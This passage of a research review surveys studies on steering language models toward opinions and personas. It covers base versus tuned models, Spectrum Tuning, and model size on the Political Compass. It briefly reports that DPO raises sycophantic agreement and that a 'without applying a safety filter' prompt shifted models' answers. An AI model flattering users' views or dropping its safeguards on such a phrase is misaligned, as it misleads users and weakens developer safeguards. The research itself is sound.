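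### Default opinions as a guide to steerability

Liu and colleagues found little evidence that narrow defaults limit steering. If they did, a model should be easier to steer towards the side it already takes. But when given the original survey questions, models were more steerable towards the stance they chose only 51.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Across all models and stances, the probability a model gave to a survey answer explained less than 2% of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018).

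This is the study's best support for the claim that a narrow default does little harm. But it may partly reflect the difference between multiple-choice answers and free writing, in which case the survey did not measure the default that matters for writing statements.

Miehling and colleagues measured models' default and steered behaviour in the same yes-or-no format across 32 traits and views, including agreeableness and political liberalism. Their steerability indices for the two opposite directions add up to roughly the share of the scale between a model's two steered positions.

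With a single statement in the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative direction, for a total of 0.78. IBM's Granite-7B-lab averaged 0.05 and 0.16, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini averaged 0.10 and 0.31. On political views alone, the Llama model scored 0.17 and 0.50, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for IBM's Granite-13B-chat-v2.

Models generally moved further in the negative direction, for example away from agreeableness. This may only reflect where they started. A model that follows instructions well and has a one-sided default would likely show the same pattern.

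Miehling and colleagues, by contrast, argue that models stay within a limited region around their default behaviour, and that alignment training makes steering difficult by moving that default. Their experiments can't establish whether training caused these limits, because all six models were already tuned. But the difference between Llama and Granite shows that an instruction-tuned model doesn't necessarily have a wide range.

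### The cost in variety

The gains in steerability came with less varied answers. Liu and colleagues turned each statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average distance between statements written for the same persona. They report that this distance, their measure of semantic diversity, fell by up to 58.2%.

The largest falls in diversity come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which averaged 0.186, compared with 0.35 to 0.54 for the other models. OpenAI did not provide an SFT version of it, so RLHF may not be the cause. Among models of the same size built on Llama 2, the RLHF models were 22% to 32% less diverse than the SFT models, and the DPO models were 11% to 17% less diverse.

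These figures include only statements that GPT-4 judged to support the requested stance. They measure how many different ways a model argues for one position, and a model could express all 60 stances while giving only one argument for each. The loss of variety may hardly matter to someone who wants a single competent statement of an unfamiliar view, but it matters more to a researcher who wants 50 statements to stand in for 50 people.

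### What happens when base models get the same request

Papers often assume that tuned models can be steered to a wider range of opinions than base models. For instance, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) states that models acquire the ability to respond to a persona prompt during instruction tuning. It supports this with improvements in tone, format and role-play observed in tuned models.

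Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, came closer to a direct test. They gave six base models and six tuned models of the same sizes identical instructions to answer in keeping with a short self-description, such as that of someone who likes to remodel homes. The models then completed two questionnaires that measure the same five personality traits. If a model plays each character consistently, its scores on the two questionnaires should agree. The table gives the average correlation between the two sets of scores.

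| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The researchers next tried to set each trait at one of nine levels, using phrases built from adjectives such as "talkative" and qualifiers such as "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level correlated at 0.80 or more with the resulting score. They included only models whose earlier answers were reliable enough, which excluded all the base models. They therefore did not compare how far the same request moves a base model and its tuned version.

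The results still favour tuned models, because a model is hard to steer usefully if its answers don't form a consistent character. But they concern personality rather than opinions, and they give little reason to credit preference tuning in particular. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM tuned with supervised instruction training, scored higher than any of the preference-tuned Llama 2-Chat models.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models on the related task of predicting how a described group of people had answered a question. A score of 100 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than giving every option an equal share. Tuning raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 13.3 to 27.6. Across all the pairs, Hu and colleagues estimated that tuning directly added 6.46 points but took away 1.74 by making the models' answers more concentrated. They think better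 instruction-following probably explains the direct gain.

However, Hu and colleagues prompted the two kinds of model differently. They read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the tuned models to state percentages in words, since tuned models do better that way. Some of the gain may come from this change of method. Instruction-following also may not be the main factor. A model that hasn't learned what retired farmers think can't be steered to answer like them, however well it follows instructions. Among eight models, scores on this task correlated at 0.79 with a test of instruction-following and at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

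Kang and colleagues also prompted the two kinds of model differently. This makes sense when the aim is to get the best results from each model, but it leaves few experiments in which only the training changes.

### Whether preference tuning adds anything to instruction tuning

Some evidence from inside the models suggests that base models already respond to opinions in the prompt, but more weakly than tuned models do. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The ten heads that most strongly carried a stated opinion in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, more than twice the 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Heads that retrieve factual answers barely changed. If this holds more widely, post-training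 strengthens a sensitivity that pretraining had already produced.

Results from pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters, also hint that tuned models are easier to steer. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) used pruning to bring out particular personas in Llama 2 13B. On a measure of wealth-seeking, the best method reached 66.0% in the base model and 70.5% in the tuned one. The difference is small, and the method steers the model without a prompt.

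Neither comparison separates preference tuning from the supervised training before it, but the intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 3 make that possible. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B version agrees with a user's stated view more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stays high through later reinforcement learning. This is the clearest sign that preference tuning itself makes a model more responsive to viewpoints. It also complicates the argument that preference tuning makes models easier to steer, because a user who mentions an opinion has not necessarily asked the model to share it.

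The same model family also provides contrary evidence. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested a method that steers OLMo 3 by changing its internal representations. The method had no effect on the base model. After supervised fine-tuning, the steering scores were 1.8 in the Instruct line and 4.2 in the Think line, and DPO lowered them to 0.6 and 1.2. All these effects are small, and changing a model's internals may have little effect even when the model follows a persona prompt. But the pattern fits a weaker version of the argument, in which instruction tuning creates steerability and preference tuning may increase or reduce it. Results also vary between developers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how much base and tuned models accommodate a person's preferences in cultural dilemmas, and found that the change differed across model families.

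A direct test would give the Pew personas to pretrained Llama 2 and to the versions of it tuned with SFT, DPO and RLHF. It would need two prompt formats, one with a plain instruction and one with a few examples of other personas and their statements. If the base model failed with the instruction but succeeded with the examples, post-training would have made its existing range of opinions easier to reach without widening it. That would still be a substantial improvement for someone typing requests into a chat window.

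## The case that post-training makes models harder to steer

Tuned models do much worse when they have to infer a viewpoint from someone's earlier answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three models on such tests and concluded that current post-training makes models worse at adapting to information in the prompt. This doesn't directly contradict the evidence that preference-tuned models are better at arguing for a stance on request, because the prompts used to gather that evidence named the stance.

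### Eliciting a skill and overriding a prior

Examples in a prompt can serve two purposes. One is to show a base model which of its existing skills to use, which Sorensen and colleagues call *capability elicitation*. For instance, if a prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence, the examples show the model that the task is translation. The model could already translate, and the correct translation of the fourth sentence doesn't depend on which three came before it.

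In-context steerability matters when a model is given some of one person's survey answers and must predict the next one. The only correct prediction is the answer that person gave, and a different person's earlier answers should lead to a different prediction.

Sorensen and colleagues compare steering a model with a respondent's answers to Bayesian reasoning. The model starts with a prior over possible respondents and updates it with each answer. A simplified example shows why a strong prior makes the model harder to steer. Suppose every respondent is either religious or secular, and each answer in the prompt is four times as likely to come from a religious person. A model that starts at even odds gives an 80% probability that the respondent is religious after one answer, and 98% after three. A model that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of a secular respondent gives only 4% after one answer and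 39% after three.

Both models give each answer the same weight, but the second starts with a much lower probability that the respondent is religious, so it needs more answers. A plain statement that the respondent is religious is far stronger evidence than a single answer. If that statement multiplies the odds by 10,000, it raises the second model's probability to 99% immediately. A tuned model could therefore follow persona prompts well and still learn slowly from examples.

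### The Spectrum Suite test

To measure this ability, Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many tasks consist of one person's responses, such as survey answers, votes on policy proposals, film ratings or judgements about whether a text is sarcastic. Others, such as predicting flips of a biased coin, don't involve opinions. Every task consists of a description followed by a series of outputs, each usually preceded by an input such as a survey question. For the World Values Survey, the description states only that the response depends on the question and its options, so all the information about the respondent comes from their earlier answers.

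The model sees *k* earlier outputs and predicts the next one. Sorensen and colleagues average the results over values of *k* from 1 to a limit that depends on the task. They use two scores:

- *Accuracy* is the percentage of cases in which the model's most likely response matches the real one.
- *Loss* is the negative log-likelihood, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the real response.

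Accuracy depends only on which response the model ranks first, but loss also depends on the probabilities and heavily penalizes confident errors. A 50% probability on the correct response gives a loss of 0.69, and a 1% probability gives 4.6.

The three models were Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Of the prompt formats tried on the tuned models, Llama did best with the plain format used for base models. Gemma and Qwen did best with a chat format with instructions to imitate the process behind the examples, including any randomness, so a lack of instructions doesn't explain their results. Each comparison counted in the table is between a tuned model and its base model on one task.

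| Measure | Tuned model worse | No significant difference | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all three models | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss on the same kind of task, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on the same kind of task, Llama | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Loss on free text, all three models | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy on general capability tests, all three models | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The published accuracy counts add up to 75 for Spectrum Suite and 23 for the capability tests, each one short of the stated total. Two of the seven improvements on Spectrum Suite were in predicting which chatbot response a person preferred, a task close to what developers train assistants on.

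The free-text results are weak evidence about opinions, even though they look dramatic. In one of these tasks, the model predicts the two or three sentences a British resident wrote on a political question. A tuned model can correctly infer the person's view and still have a high loss because it assigns more probability to the polished wording of an assistant.

The capability tests, which cover school and university exam questions, reading comprehension, film-review sentiment and similar tasks, serve as a control. As before, the prompts include examples. If tuned models were bad at handling long lists of examples, their accuracy should have fallen here too. But a tuned model can answer an exam question correctly while ignoring the examples, so the control doesn't show that these models still learn from them.

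### Overconfidence and failure to move

Two of the multiple-choice tasks concern social and political opinions. One is the World Values Survey. The other shows the model one or two of a British resident's earlier answers, then asks how strongly, on a seven-point scale, that person agrees with a policy proposal. The middle column below converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the real answers.

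| Task and model | Loss, base → tuned | Typical probability of the real answer | Accuracy, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, Gemma | 1.50 → 4.10 | 22% → 1.7% | 42.1% → 40.4% |
| World Values Survey, Qwen | 1.74 → 4.35 | 18% → 1.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% |
| World Values Survey, Llama | 1.57 → 1.76 | 21% → 17% | 41.6% → 39.4% |
| British policy views, Gemma | 2.50 → 10.5 | 8% → 0.003% | 24.4% → 22.4% |
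| British policy views, Qwen | 2.62 → 9.10 | 7% → 0.01% | 20.3% → 22.0% |
| British policy views, Llama | 2.58 → 2.74 | 8% → 6% | 20.2% → 19.0% |

On the World Values Survey, tuning cut the probability that Gemma assigned to the person's real answer by a factor of 13, but its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The lower accuracy can explain almost none of the 2.60 rise in loss. If every question had five options, and a model assigned its top answer a probability equal to its accuracy and divided the rest evenly, its loss would rise by only 0.02, from 1.48 at Gemma's base accuracy to 1.50 at its tuned accuracy.

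Nearly all of that increase comes from overconfidence. The tuned model picked the right answer about as often as the base model but gave the alternatives far too little probability. If it was certain whenever it was right, it must have typically given the real answer a probability of only about 0.1% when it was wrong. Sorensen and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model assigns to answers and how often those answers are right. For Gemma on this survey, it rose from 0.015 to 0.223.

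Overconfidence alone can't reduce accuracy, because it makes the model's top answer more probable without changing which answer that is. The 35 significant falls in accuracy therefore need another explanation, such as a failure to move away from the prior when the examples warrant it. However, on the five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues held out for testing, the tuned models' accuracy averaged only about 1% below that of the base models.

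Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that the tuned models moved as far as the base models, because a model that ignored the examples and always chose the most popular answer would still be right fairly often. Averaging over different numbers of examples hides how much each additional example helped. A better comparison would start with no examples and track the change as examples are added.

Another useful check would be to raise the tuned model's temperature, which flattens its probabilities without changing how it ranks the answers. If its loss then matched the base model's, overconfidence would explain all of its extra loss. Sorensen and colleagues varied the temperature only in separate tests of how many different valid outputs a model could generate.

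Llama's results help to distinguish overconfidence from lower accuracy. On the World Values Survey, its loss and calibration error rose only slightly after post-training, but its accuracy fell by 2.2 points, the most of the three models. Training a model to be an assistant therefore does not have to make it extremely overconfident, and its accuracy can fall slightly even when it does not become so.

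Loss is an imperfect measure of steerability, as the British task shows. Dividing the probability evenly among the seven answers would give each one 14%, more than any of the base models gave the real answer. The base models probably put some of their probability on text that wasn't one of the options. Loss therefore reflects how well a model follows the answer format as well as how well it predicts the person.

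Steering could fail for at least two reasons. The model may have such a strong prior that a few answers aren't enough to change its prediction, which is one explanation Sorensen and colleagues propose. Or it may give too little weight to each answer. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) provides evidence of the second problem, although for facts rather than opinions. Instruction-tuned models relied less than base models on short statements that contradicted what they had learned, but a fluent, coherent passage could still change their answers. The same attention heads handled the conflict before and after tuning, but their influence shifted towards what the model had learned.

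If opinions work the same way, tuned models would give less weight to a bare list of survey answers, and a prose description of the same person might shift their responses further. The effect of tuning may also reverse during training. Dierking and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' reliance on information that contradicted memorized facts rose and then fell during instruction tuning.

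### How Spectrum Tuning works

Post-training usually rewards a single good response to each prompt. Spectrum Tuning, the method that Sorensen and colleagues propose as a remedy, instead trains a model on many different outputs from the same source. It has five steps:

1. Start with a base model. Copy the numerical representations of a few formatting markers from its tuned version, because the base model has never learned them.
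2. Choose a task, such as one person's survey answers, and shuffle the examples so that their order carries no information.
3. Join the description and the examples into one sequence. Leave out the description 20% of the time, so that the model also learns to work from examples alone.
4. Have the model predict each output from everything before it, and calculate the loss on the outputs only. If there is no description, skip the first output, since the model has nothing to base a prediction on.
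5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and go through the data only once.

A single rule therefore trains two abilities. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over the possible answers in realistic proportions. For later outputs, it does best by using the earlier ones to narrow that distribution. Training on the data only once encourages the model to estimate the distribution, because it can't memorize particular answers through repetition.

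Spectrum Tuning measures loss only on the response, as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) commonly does. The two differ mainly in their data. For a question about trust in government, ordinary SFT might show the model one recommended answer, while Spectrum Tuning shows it many people's answers, each in the context of that person's other answers.

The training data contained about 38,800 sequences, including answers from OpinionQA and votes from Polis, an online platform for public consultation. Sorensen and colleagues kept the World Values Survey and the British policy questions out of training, so doing well on them requires generalizing to new surveys, though not to a new kind of task.

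### Whether the loss is reversible

On the World Values Survey, Spectrum Tuning reduced loss to 1.36 for Gemma, 1.48 for Qwen and 1.42 for Llama, lower than in both the base and instruction-tuned models. Accuracy was 42.6%, 44.3% and 41.7%, respectively. Across 15 multiple-choice comparisons with the base models, loss was lower in 14 and tied in one. Accuracy was higher in three, lower in two and not significantly different in ten. The method therefore usually predicted answers about as accurately as the base models, but assigned better probabilities to them.

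On the British policy questions, Spectrum Tuning reduced loss from the base model's 2.62 to 1.97 for Qwen and from 2.58 to 1.99 for Llama. At those losses, a model typically gives the real answer a probability of only about 14%, which is about what it would get by dividing the probability evenly among the seven options. The models may have had little chance to do better, since they had only one or two earlier answers to learn from.

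Sorensen and colleagues also tried variations of Spectrum Tuning. The table shows scores relative to the standard version, averaged across the three model families and the test tasks.

| Model | Multiple-choice loss | Accuracy | Free-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary tuned model | 2.62 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
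| Spectrum Tuning from the tuned model | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Same method from the base model, using only capability data | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Same method from the base model, with loss only on the first output | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The version that started from already tuned models offers the best evidence on whether post-training destroys the ability to adapt. Its multiple-choice loss fell from 2.62 to 1.08, below that of the base models, and its accuracy was slightly higher than theirs. A relatively short period of training recovered most of what the tuned models had lost. They are unlikely to have relearned how people's opinions fit together from so little data, so they probably kept most of that knowledge through post-training.

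The last two rows suggest that much of the improvement over the base models has little to do with learning to infer people's views. One variation trained only on tasks with correct answers, and the other never practised predicting an output from earlier ones, yet both achieved about five-sixths of the reduction in multiple-choice loss. The models may mainly have learned to keep their probability on valid answers and to avoid overconfidence. This fits the aims stated in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), which uses Spectrum Tuning to predict how individual annotators will label a text. Those aims include better calibration and teaching the model to predict only the outputs, as well as better learning from examples.

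A variation with more frequent parameter updates gives better evidence that training can improve the predictions themselves. Sorensen and colleagues suspected that they had undertrained the original models, so they reduced the batch size (the number of sequences processed before each update) from 2,048 to 512. Accuracy on the World Values Survey then rose to between 44.5% and 45.2%, about three to four points above the base models. Average multiple-choice loss also rose, by 5%, another case in which one measure improved while the other worsened.

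Spectrum Tuning is itself a form of post-training, so these results show that post-training need not make a model harder to steer with examples, but not that a good assistant can be as flexible. The Spectrum-Tuned Gemma scored 0.41 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 5.9 on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of chat responses. Google's tuned version scored 0.81 and 53.8. Sorensen and colleagues published these scores only for models that started from base weights, so it is unclear how much assistant behaviour survives when the method starts from a tuned model. They raise the possibility that good chat performance and flexibility are fundamentally in tension.

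Some resistance to steering is also intentional, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests. A Spectrum-Tuned model is trained to match any description and examples, including harmful ones, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that developers would need to add safeguards.

### Which stage of training is responsible

Sorensen and colleagues compared base models only with the final released versions, so they can't tell whether supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or later reinforcement learning makes models harder to steer. They suggest two possible causes: reinforcement learning and DPO concentrate probability on the highest-reward response, and much of post-training uses tasks with one correct answer. They recommend testing the intermediate stages separately.

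The OLMo 3 scores in Michael Clark's *AntiPaSTO* come from a comparison of this kind, though with a very different form of steering. Clark wrote 800 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described the model as honest or dishonest. He used the resulting differences in the model's internal activity to train a small add-on that could push the model toward honesty or dishonesty, then tested it on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values.

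The score, Steering F1, rewards answers that change in the intended direction. It subtracts those that change in the wrong direction and penalizes changes on unrelated questions, such as one about the model's favourite colour. The percentages in brackets give the share of honesty-related answers that changed.

| Stage | Instruct line | Think line |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After SFT | 1.8 (5.3%) | 4.2 (9.6%) |
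| After DPO | 0.6 (3.3%) | 1.2 (3.6%) |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.3 (2.5%) | 6.4 (14.5%) |

After the drop from DPO, reinforcement learning had opposite effects in the two lines. In the Instruct line, it trained the model on human preferences and on refusing harmful requests, and the score fell further. In the Think line, it rewarded correct answers in areas such as mathematics and programming, and the score rose above its post-SFT level. Clark hypothesizes that safety training blocks attempts to change the model's persona, while reasoning training keeps its internal representations flexible. The two lines differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish the cause.

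The differences could also be noise. Clark reports that scores typically vary by 5 to 7 points (one standard deviation) between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The biggest change between any two stages is about that large, and he gives no measure of variation for the individual stages. Honesty is also an unusual target, because developers train models to be honest but may have no view on most survey questions.

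Clark also tried ordinary persona prompts on the final Think model. Telling it to be honest and telling it to be dishonest both lowered its average honesty score from 0.3 to −0.4. In at least this case, a tuned model didn't follow a simple request to change its behaviour, but there is no matching result for the base model.

The base model scored zero, even though base models did best on Spectrum Suite. Clark suggests it may have failed because it can't follow instructions. His method relies on the model responding differently to the words "honest" and "dishonest" in a description of itself, and a base model may treat that description as just more text. Spectrum Suite instead provides a pattern to continue, which is what pretraining teaches a model to do.

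## The case that larger models can be moved further

A third view is that larger instruction-tuned models can express more positions on request than smaller ones, and shift further when a prompt names a viewpoint. The main evidence comes from two research groups that both used the Political Compass Test, whose two axes each run from −10 to +10.

### Coverage in small and large models

Bernardelle and colleagues tested seven open instruction-tuned models, four with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three with 70 billion or slightly more. Each model answered the 62 statements as each of 200,000 personas, giving 12.4 million answers per model. The personas came from PersonaHub, a collection of machine-written descriptions that covers many occupations and interests but doesn't represent any real population.

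Coverage is the percentage of cells in the compass grid that are occupied. The paper's appendix doesn't give the total number of cells. A finer grid would generally lower the percentages for the same answers, so the figures are useful for comparing these models with one another but mean little on their own. Spread is the personas' average distance from their centre.

| Model | Coverage | Spread |
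|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0% | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.7% | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1% | 1.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.1% | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.4% | 1.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3% | 1.57 |
| Zephyr-7B | 17.2% | 1.23 |

Coverage of the compass rose with size in both families that include a small and a large model, and more than doubled in Qwen. At 70B, Llama 3.1 and the later Llama 3.3 gave similar results. But model family mattered about as much as size. Llama-3.1-8B covered nearly as much of the compass as a Qwen model nine times larger.

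In their discussion, Bernardelle and colleagues write that larger models showed greater dispersion. Dispersion did rise with model size in Qwen, but it fell slightly in Llama.

Coverage can grow without an increase in spread because a single persona is enough to fill a cell. Suppose the grid had 1,000 cells. Llama's gain of 14 percentage points would then be 140 extra cells, which 140 personas could fill. If each of those personas moved six units further from the centre, the average distance across all 200,000 personas would rise by only 0.004 units. The average would still fall if the other personas moved slightly closer to the centre.

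Figures for each quarter of the compass, from the first version of the paper, fit this explanation. Between Llama-3.1-8B and the 70B model, coverage rose from 11.8% to 38.4% in the quarter that the smaller model covered least, but only from 56.9% to 61.6% in the quarter it covered most. The larger Llama therefore reached many positions that the smaller one missed, although its personas were on average no further apart. In Qwen, coverage rose by at least about 17 points in every quarter, and the personas as a whole also moved apart.

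Larger models also responded more strongly to the subject of a persona description. Bernardelle and colleagues grouped the personas into 15 themes and compared each theme with the model's overall pattern. History personas leaned economically left, and business personas leaned right. Overtly political personas appeared unusually often near two opposite corners of the compass. The small and large Llama and Qwen models deviated in broadly the same directions, but the large ones deviated more. The deviations came mostly from a few statements, such as whether people should be able to buy and sell land. Some descriptions contain open political cues ("a socialist historian"), so the result doesn't show how much a model infers from an occupation alone.

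### Adding a political label

In the experiment with political labels, for example, "a retired Olympic athlete" became "a right leaning authoritarian retired Olympic athlete" or "a left leaning libertarian retired Olympic athlete". The table shows how far each label moved the average persona. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right or towards authoritarian views, so a left-libertarian label should produce negative ones.

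| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.59 | 1.36 | 2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.55 | 6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.52 | 3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.67 | 7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.20 | 6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
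| Mistral-7B | 1.42 | 2.66 | 0.68 | −1.25 |
| Zephyr-7B | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.12 | −1.09 |

With 200,000 matched personas, even a trivial shift would be statistically significant, so the size of the shifts matters more than the significance tests.

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. In Llama 3.1, the social shift almost doubled between 8B and 70B, while the economic shift hardly changed. In Qwen, both shifts were several times larger at 72B. The left-libertarian label moved all the large models in the intended direction on both axes, but it moved three of the four small ones to the economic right. Qwen2.5-7B moved 2.83 points to the right on the economic axis, while Qwen2.5-72B moved 1.77 points to the left.

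The distance between the two steered positions is the difference between the two labels' shifts. On the social axis, this distance grew from 4.7 points in the smaller Llama 3.1 model to 9.1 in the larger one, and from 1.8 to 9.2 in Qwen. On the economic axis, Qwen2.5-7B ended up 1.2 points further right as a "left leaning libertarian" than as a "right leaning authoritarian". In Qwen2.5-72B, the two positions were in the correct order and 7.3 points apart.

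Some of these shifts differ from those found in an earlier study. In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas*, Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on small models from the same four families, and recommended repeating it at 70B and above. The left-libertarian label moved Qwen 0.15 points and Mistral 2.18 points to the economic left, whereas in the later study it moved them 2.83 and 0.68 points to the right. The wrong-way shifts in small models may therefore depend as much on the details of the procedure as on model size.

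The effect of the right-authoritarian label on social views was much more consistent. For each small model, the two studies' results differed by at most 1.1 points. The effect grew by much more than that with model size, by 3.5 points in Llama 3.1 and 5.5 in Qwen. These increases are the strongest evidence in these experiments that larger models move further.

### Personas at four sizes

Comparing only two sizes per family can't show whether steerability rises steadily with size or jumps at some point. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They tested each model with no persona, with a centrist persona, and with a persona from each of the compass's four quarters.

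They also varied the prompts far more widely. For each persona, they sampled 300 combinations of language (from 14), instructions, option order, answer format and persona wording. They repeated this at three levels of numerical precision and averaged the results, so any finding is less likely to depend on one unusual prompt.

Debevc and colleagues calculated each model's position on the compass from the probabilities it gave the four options, not from written answers. The test's owners don't publish its scoring formula, so the researchers submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and worked out the weights from the scores it returned. By their reconstruction, 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither.

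Gemma 3 12B had an average economic score of −2.73 by default. It scored +6.94 as a laissez-faire persona and −7.42 as a Marxist, a difference of 14.4 points on a 20-point scale.

The researchers also took each model's most probable answer to every statement and checked which side of the axis it supported. Gemma 3 27B gave left-wing answers to 89% of the economic statements as an authoritarian-left persona and 15% as a libertarian-right persona, a range of 74 percentage points. The table gives this range for every model, using the two most widely separated personas on each axis.

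| Model | Economic range (percentage points) | Social range (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33 | 31 |
| Qwen3 14B | 39 | 48 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59 | 64 |

The range widened with each increase in model size in both families. Most of Gemma's increase came between 4B and 12B, while Qwen's was more gradual. Gemma 3 12B had a slightly wider range than Qwen3 32B. Gemma 3 1B did no better than chance with any persona, so its position near the centre of the compass isn't evidence of moderate views.

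These ranges measure only which side an answer supports, not how strongly. They complement the PersonaHub results because they test whether a model can reach a named position, while PersonaHub coverage depends on which positions the model associates with thousands of mostly non-political descriptions.

### Why some directions are harder than others

In most of the label experiments, right-authoritarian cues had a larger effect than left-libertarian ones. Llama-3.1-70B moved 7.18 points on the social axis with the right-authoritarian cue and 1.90 with the left-libertarian one. Both papers from Bernardelle's group suggest that this is because most personas already start in the left-libertarian quarter, so a left-libertarian label has little to change. That label also makes the personas more alike. In Llama-3.1-70B, it reduced their spread from 1.45 to 0.74, while the right-authoritarian label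 increased it to 2.28.

The scores for Gemma 3 12B show how much the starting point can matter. The laissez-faire persona moved the model 9.7 points to the right, about twice as far as the Marxist persona moved it to the left. But the model started at −2.73, which left 12.7 points of room on the right and 7.3 on the left. As shares of the available room, the two shifts were much closer, at 76% to the right and 65% to the left.

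Bernardelle and colleagues (2024) also suggest that left-libertarian narratives may be more common in the training data. That might explain why models lean that way by default, but neither study examined the training data or compared different kinds of post-training.

The wording of the label may also be a cause. In American usage, "libertarian" often means a supporter of free markets, so a small model may react to that word more than to "left leaning". Neither paper from Bernardelle's group tests this, but the results from Debevc and colleagues are compatible with it. In all seven models above 1B, the libertarian-left persona gave fewer left-wing economic answers than the authoritarian-left one, and the libertarian-right persona gave more right-wing answers than the authoritarian-right one. The personas also differed in other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

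The Gemma and Qwen models had the most trouble with the authoritarian-left persona. Across the seven models above 1B parameters, an average of 74% of economic answers were left-wing, as requested, but only 48% of social answers were authoritarian. The next table shows the share of authoritarian social answers with no persona and with each of the two authoritarian personas.

| Model | No persona | Authoritarian-left | Authoritarian-right |
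|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 48% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35% | 47% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 53% | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45% | 50% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 40% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | 36% | 44% | 66% |
| Qwen3 32B | 31% | 46% | 75% |

Debevc and colleagues compare these answers with a chance level of 50% and conclude that the persona usually fails to move models in the authoritarian direction. The persona rarely produced a majority of authoritarian answers, but it did raise their share above each model's default. The increase was greater in the larger models, at 23 points in Gemma 3 27B and 15 in Qwen3 32B, compared with only 5 in the 4B models.

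The larger models can give authoritarian answers, since the largest model of each family did so 75% to 81% of the time with the authoritarian-right persona. Refusals don't explain the difference either. In a separate English-only test, the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, and a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the authoritarian-left persona's written answers to social questions.

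Some of those explanations suggest that the questionnaire is part of the problem. Playing the authoritarian-left persona, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. It also disagreed with "an eye for an eye", arguing for reforming offenders and addressing the social causes of crime. The test scores both answers as libertarian, but a supporter of a one-party communist state could plausibly give them. In such cases the model may play the persona reasonably well and still miss the target. Debevc and colleagues consider this mismatch a possible cause, along with a shortage of authoritarian-left views in the training data and the effects of post-training, but their experiment can't tell these causes apart.

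Some prompts in the written test told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". This moved social scores in the authoritarian direction in all 12 model set-ups, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Models became more willing, for instance, to agree that a one-party state avoids the arguments that delay progress. Some of their usual libertarian lean may therefore come from a reluctance, learned in post-training, to endorse such statements. But the instruction didn't reliably help them play a persona, because a convincing persona has to disagree with some statements as well as agree with others. It clearly improved their answers in 18 of 48 comparisons and clearly worsened them in 15.

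### Why size might matter

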